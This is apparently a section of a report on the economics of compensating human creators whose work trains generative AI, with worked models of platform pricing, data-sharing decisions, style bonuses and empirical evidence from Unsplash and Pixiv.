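The premium for verified human work depends on how much uncertainty the verification removes. Let q be the fraction of unverified works that are human, and s the value of a synthetic work for training relative to a human one. A buyer who cares only about training value should pay a premium of up to

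1 ÷ [q + (1 − q) × s] − 1

If half of the unverified works are human and the synthetic ones are half as useful as the human ones, the premium for verified human works is 33%. It rises to 100% if the synthetic works are useless and falls to zero if they are as useful as human ones. If 95% of the unverified works are human, the premium is only about 5%, even if the synthetic ones are useless.

Research on model collapse doesn't provide a general value for s, which depends on the model and on how much human data it already has. So it doesn't support a fixed bonus for all human work, some of which, such as another photograph of a sunset, probably adds little. It gives more support to paying extra for human work in styles that are rare in the training data, where losing a few examples could matter most.

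Older work may not need special verification. If a reliable record shows that Cleo's archive existed before music generators did, a generator didn't make it. New musicians would have to provide more evidence, and a large premium would give others a reason to fake that evidence.

A platform could instead set payments without determining who made a work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* proposes extra payments that depend on the type of content and what else is on the platform, so no AI detector is needed. In its model, generators produce too much of some types and too little of others, so well-chosen payments encourage people to make valuable work by hand. But the model assumes that AI users can't control which type of content they get, and Dan can ask for whichever type pays best.

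## How creators and platforms respond to being paid or paying

Payment rules also affect how platforms and creators behave. A platform that pays for training data may treat its creators' sales differently, and creators may make more work, make less or leave. Several economic models predict these responses, but hardly any of the field evidence comes from schemes that pay creators.

### When a training payment costs a creator her sales

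Luo and colleagues model an image platform with two photographers, one better than the other. The platform sets one price for both photographers' pictures and another for pictures from its own AI generator, which it trains on their work. In their main example, photographers get 30% of the income from their own sales. Without training payments, the platform keeps all of the generator's income, and photographers must allow training if they want to sell there. With training payments, photographers can refuse to allow training, and those who agree share 30% of the generator's income equally.

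The table scales that example up to 1,000 customers, who each buy at most one picture, and converts its units to dollars. Incomes are net of the photographers' costs of staying on the platform.

| | Before AI | AI, no training payments | AI, with training payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
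| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $260 | $277 | $814 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $52 | $0 | $712 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |
| Total surplus | $2,352 | $5,187 | $5,443 |

Without training payments, the platform earns $5.50 from each AI picture and only $2.46 from each photographer's picture, so it would gain by raising the photographers' price to push customers towards AI. But the weaker photographer has no other income, and at $3.51 her 30% share of 49 sales just covers her costs of $52. If the price were any higher, she would leave and withdraw her training data.

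With payments, she gets $763 from the generator's income, so she stays even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can now raise the price to $6.25. Nobody would pay more than $4.00 for one of her pictures, so her sales fall to zero. She still has no reason to refuse training, because she would lose the $763 and regain no customers at that price. The AI pictures are no better or cheaper than before, and the only change is that the platform no longer has to protect her sales to keep her data.

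Both photographers earn much more with payments. Consumer surplus, the difference between what pictures are worth to customers and what they pay, almost disappears because the platform charges AI customers exactly what the picture is worth to them and charges everyone else more than before. Total surplus, the sum of the photographers' incomes, the platform's profit and consumer surplus, still rises by 5% because more customers get a picture that matches their taste.

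The platform loses $400 by paying, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. If the weaker photographer's costs were above about $85 instead of $52, and the other photographer's costs rose in proportion, the platform would choose to pay. Keeping the weaker photographer through sales would then require such a low price that sharing the AI income would be cheaper.

Payments also change how the platform responds as AI improves. Without them, the platform raises only the AI price, and the photographers' price and sales stay the same. With them, it raises both prices until the generator's pictures are as good as the stronger photographer's. At that point she, like the weaker photographer, sells nothing, and each of them gets $1,050 a month from training alone if the 1,000 customers buy monthly.

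### Which assumptions produce this result

The generator in this model earns nothing without the photographers' data, so the weaker photographer has far more bargaining power than a single contributor to a large library would. If she left, the platform's profit would fall from $4,289 to at most $858. A real platform would have little reason to protect her sales.

The result also depends on the creator being able to take her data with her when she leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to preserve sales, even if it didn't pay for training. She might then lose her customers whether or not the platform paid, and the payment would at least give her some income. The model is therefore a weak argument against training payments on large platforms, but a good reason to check what happens to sales after payments begin.

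The generator's quality also matters. Training on both photographers makes its pictures at least as good as the average of theirs, and so always better than the weaker photographer's. Pricing each photographer separately wouldn't help her, because the platform could earn at most $2.80 from one of her pictures (its 70% of $4.00), compared with $3.85 from an AI picture after paying for training.

In an extension, customers have to put effort into prompting. The platform lowers the AI price to compensate, and the weaker photographer still sells nothing when the effort is moderate. In the example, she regains customers once they would pay more than about $3.62 to avoid the effort. At $5.50, the generator earns nothing.

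Another extension pays each photographer according to how much her work improves the generator. Prices and sales stay the same, but $208 moves from the weaker photographer to the stronger one. If the weaker photographer's pictures improved the generator only about a tenth as much as the example assumes, her payment would no longer cover her costs, though she would stay on the platform under an equal split. A platform that ties payment more closely to contribution can therefore lose contributors it would keep under a cruder rule.

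A flat-fee streaming service can recommend Ana's songs less, though it can't raise their price. If the platform in the worked example owned the synthetic catalogue and paid nothing for training, it would earn 4.7 cents for each play it moved from Ana to the catalogue. If it paid half to contributors, it would gain only 2.3 cents, but it could also worry less about Ana leaving. Which effect matters more would depend on how much the platform needed her new recordings to train the model.

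### Choosing whether to share data

Luo and colleagues concentrate on prices. Other researchers have studied whether creators would agree to training at all. In a 2024 model by Fan Yao and colleagues, human creators compete for attention with an AI trained on their work and cannot choose whether to share it. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) adds that choice. In its model, the platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to the quality of the work they supply.

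A creator does best by sharing all her work if ρ is larger than the share of all attention she would have by withholding it, and by sharing nothing if ρ is smaller. Popular creators therefore need a higher payout to share, because they have more to lose from a stronger AI competitor.

This can be applied to Ana and Ben by leaving Cleo out and assuming that the synthetic catalogue gets two plays for every three that the musicians who share get. That gives it 240 plays if both share, 100 if only Ana does and 140 if only Ben does. Half of the catalogue's income goes to the musicians who share, in proportion to their plays.

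| Who shares | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $11.67 | $16.33 |
| Only Ana | $12.17 | $12.78 |
| Only Ben | $8.40 | $15.68 |
| Both | $9.33 | $13.07 |

If neither shares, Ana has 42% of all plays, so a payout of 50% is enough to persuade her to share. Her decision creates an AI competitor and costs Ben $3.55. Ben then gains 29 cents by sharing too. Both end up about 20% poorer than if neither had shared, and neither can do better by withdrawing alone. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

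At GEMA's 30% rate, neither musician would be the first to share, so in this small example a lower payout would leave them both better off. Lowering the payout wouldn't have this effect on a large platform. A musician with a millionth of all plays would share if creators got anything more than a millionth of the AI revenue, because her refusal would hardly weaken the AI. An offer that people accept voluntarily can still leave them worse off as a group, which is another reason to bargain together.

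Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, study a company that makes content and decides how much data to give an AI rival, which can also buy data from experts. In one possible outcome, the company shares just enough that the rival chooses not to buy the expert data. The company may even be willing to pay the rival to take its data, presumably because the rival would be a bigger threat with expert data. The strategic value of a data deal can therefore be quite different from what the data adds to the model, so the deal's price may be a poor guide to what other contributors should get.

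### A bonus for work that people want

A platform could instead pay to encourage new human work. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Wee Chaimanowong of the Chinese University of Hong Kong proposes payments that would do this without needing an AI detector.

In the model, each creator can make one work by hand, in her own style and at a cost, or use AI for free and get a random style. If p is the density of customers who want a style and q is the density of works in it, a creator earns

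(1 − γ) × (p ÷ q)^α

from each work, where γ is the platform's share of revenue and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly crowding reduces earnings. Works in neglected styles, which the generator produces too rarely, therefore earn more. The bonus rule is

bonus = w if the creator's ordinary revenue from the work is at least v, and 0 otherwise

Everyone who qualifies gets the same bonus, however far above the threshold they are.

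Chaimanowong gives an example with two equally popular styles and a generator that produces one of them 90% of the time. In the table, there are 1,000 creators, a work costs $10 to make by hand, and it would also earn $10 if supply matched demand. The bonus is close to the one that would earn the platform the most.

| | No bonus | $6 bonus for works earning at least $13.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the neglected style | 142 | 277 |
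| Works made by hand | 47 | 197 |
| Earnings per work in the crowded style | $7.64 | $8.32 |
| Earnings per work in the neglected style, before the bonus | $18.75 | $13.43 |

Without a bonus, someone who works by hand in the neglected style makes $8.75 after costs. Someone who uses AI also makes $8.75 on average, since 90% of AI works earn $7.64 and 10% earn $18.75. The bonus makes handmade work more attractive, so its supply grows until its earnings fall and the two options are equal again.

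The platform spends about $1,660 on bonuses and gets 150 more handmade works, or about $11 each. About 29% of the bonus money goes to AI works that happened to be in the neglected style, because works in that style qualify however they were made. The platform's profit still rises by 2.4%, since customers find more of what they want.

However, the platform in the example keeps 85% of revenue, while Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30–45%. With the same formulas and the same cost for handmade work (equal to what a work would earn in a balanced market), the bonus raises profit only if the platform keeps more than about 64% of revenue. At lower commissions, too much of the extra revenue goes to creators. A platform might still want the bonus for other reasons, such as keeping a supply of human training data, but it would have to accept lower profit.

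The bonus can reduce AI use only so far. Chaimanowong proves that some creators always use AI under this rule and that none strictly prefers to work by hand. The mix of works on offer matches demand exactly only if the generator's output does. If the generator is good enough, everyone uses AI unless the bonus is large. For example, if it produced the neglected style 20% of the time instead of 10%, a bonus below about $4.50 would have no effect, and the platform would earn most by paying no bonus.

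Setting the bonus too high can make the market unstable. So many creators move into a style that its earnings fall below the threshold, and then they all lose the bonus and leave. Chaimanowong suggests this matters less in practice, because real earnings vary randomly and not everyone would cross the threshold at once.

The strongest case for the bonus comes from a simulation of ten periods, in which each new generator learns from the works of the previous period. Customers want two distinct styles. Without a bonus, most works end up between the two styles, where few customers want them. The best bonus tested kept both styles available and raised the platform's total profit by 8%. A larger bonus brought in more revenue in the last period but cost so much that total profit rose by only 2%. The platform kept 90% of revenue, so the profit figures may again be too favourable.

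On a streaming service, the platform would have to apply the threshold to tracks instead of suppliers. In the worked example, the synthetic catalogue earns $11.20 and Ana earns $7.00, so a threshold for suppliers would favour the catalogue. If Ana has 50 recordings and the catalogue has 1,000, Ana averages 14 cents per track and the catalogue averages 1.1 cents, so a threshold between those figures would favour Ana. But a popular AI track would still qualify, bots could push others over the threshold, and people like Dan could generate whichever style pays best.

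### What creators did when AI arrived

The clearest evidence of how creators respond when their work is used to train AI comes from Unsplash, a free stock-photo site. In 2020, it released 25,000 of its images for training commercial AI. Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in that dataset with others who had behaved similarly before the release. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, those in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images on average and were more likely to leave the site.

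Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and so did people with more images in the dataset. The drop grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. The photographers' Instagram activity didn't change significantly, so they don't seem to have moved their pictures there. The researchers estimate that over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

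Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less. Some may have objected to the lack of consent, and others may have feared competition. The photographers were also three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that doesn't allow AI training on its images. They may have wanted the money, the protection from training, or both, so the study can't show whether paying them for AI training would have kept them uploading.

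Competition from AI works can also lead creators to produce less, whether or not anyone trained on their work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, around the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. The generator was much better at single illustrations than at comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. A month after the launch, AI made up about 22% of new illustration posts and 4% of new comic posts.

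Illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1% less than they would have if they had followed comic artists' trend. The drop was 14.3% for those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, and was disproportionately large among the most productive 1%. Illustrations also got fewer bookmarks per post, which matters because artists turn that attention into subscribers and commissions. Uploads and bookmarks fell most for subjects with the most AI posts, which suggests that competition from those posts was at least part of the cause. If AI also discouraged some comic artists, the true effect would be larger than 10.1%.

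The 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI adapted by using fewer of the tags popular with AI users and drawing characters from a wider range of franchises. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists adopted AI, so those who gained from it were mostly newcomers.

A platform's AI policy may also affect how active creators are. Fu's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) compares two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art, at least in the short term. If a platform introduces a generator and a training payment at the same time, uploads could therefore fall even if the payment itself encourages them.

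*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* offers a more optimistic theory. In its model of a shared resource, such as a question-and-answer site, people have more reason to make contributions that take more effort once AI can make similar contributions, so overall quality rises. The Pixiv artists who avoided AI-heavy tags partly fit this theory, but they also posted less, and different subjects aren't necessarily harder or better.

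### Are the payments large enough to matter?

No platform seems to have published a comparison of uploads, departures or opt-outs before and after training payments began. Adobe Stock has grown since its first Firefly bonus, but most of that growth came from AI images, so it shows little about how the payments affected contributors. Without direct evidence, the best way to estimate their effect is to compare the payments with the cost of making new work.

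A photographer who values her time at $15 an hour and spends half an hour taking, editing and tagging a picture has put $7.50 worth of time into it. A yearly bonus of 4 cents per photo, the rate some Adobe contributors reported, would take almost 190 years to cover that. She takes the picture because she expects to sell it or because she enjoys photography, so the bonus can hardly affect her decision.

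Payments for music would also be small. If AI tracks have 0.16–0.49% of paid plays, and half of their income goes to human musicians in proportion to plays, a musician who earns $1,000 a month from streaming would get between 80 cents and $2.46 a month. Charging AI companies would raise more. If Suno paid 30% of its $300 million in subscription revenue, and the money were divided in the same way among the musicians on Spotify, she would get about $8 a month, which is still less than the price of an hour in a studio.

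Book payments are the exception. Anthropic's settlement payment of $3,127 per title would cover about five weeks of full-time work at $15 an hour, or half that if a publisher took its share. The settlement doesn't pay for new books, but a reliable payment of that size for each new book could persuade some authors to write another.

Small payments could still affect whether people allow training on work they have already made. Leaving 10,000 old photos in a dataset takes no effort, so $400 a year might well stop someone from opting out. High participation would therefore show that contributors prefer the money to nothing, but not that the scheme keeps anyone creating.

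### Paying for past work and paying for new work

A payment for existing recordings gives Ana no reason to make another, and a share of continuing revenue may give her hardly any. If Ana, Ben and Cleo divide the $5.60 equally, she earns nothing extra from recording another song. If they divide it by number of recordings, her 51st recording adds half a cent a month. Even that gain disappears if Ben and Cleo expand their catalogues at the same rate, because they still share $5.60.

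The same problem arises with the photographers in Luo and colleagues' model. The weaker one earns $712 for staying on the platform, but the model fixes the quality of her work, so it doesn't show whether she would keep taking pictures. On a real platform, a contributor could stay but stop producing new work.

Paying for past work can still be right. If a company profits from Cleo's archive, she has a claim to some of the money even if she never records again. The payment may also encourage new work if creators come to expect that they will be paid for later models too. Adobe's bonus gives them little reason to expect that, because Adobe won't commit to repeating it.

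A scheme meant to produce new work should pay only for works made after it starts, and preferably for kinds that are in short supply. Even then, much of the money goes to work that people would have made anyway. Suppose musicians would record 1,000 songs without a bonus and 1,050 with a bonus of $5 per song. The scheme spends $5,250 to get 50 more songs, or $105 for each additional song. Commissioning the missing songs may be cheaper, especially if an AI company needs a particular language or instrument.

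### Signs a platform could monitor

A platform already has most of the data it needs to notice these responses. The trends below are more informative when the platform separates professionals from casual contributors, because the Unsplash and Pixiv studies both found stronger reactions among people with more at stake.

| Change after payments begin | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| More paid contributors have no sales or plays | The platform is replacing their sales with training payments |
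| Saves or follows per human work fall | AI works are taking attention, and fewer uploads may follow |
| Uploads fall most in subjects with many AI works | Competition is discouraging creators more than training is |
| The most popular contributors opt out first | The payout is too low to make up for stronger AI competition |
| Earnings per work differ more between styles | Some styles are crowded and others neglected |
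| Many works earn just enough for a bonus | People are buying or faking plays to qualify |

A drop in uploads is weak evidence of a payment's effect without a comparison group, since a platform may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. The best test would be to introduce the payment for a random half of contributors a few months before the rest. The trial would need many contributors, because a few upload constantly and most hardly ever do. If the standard deviation of monthly uploads is twice the average, a platform would need about 6,300 contributors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change. The platform should also fund the trial with separate money, because payments from the shared pool would reduce the unpaid group's earnings. That group might then upload less, which would make the payments look more effective than they were.
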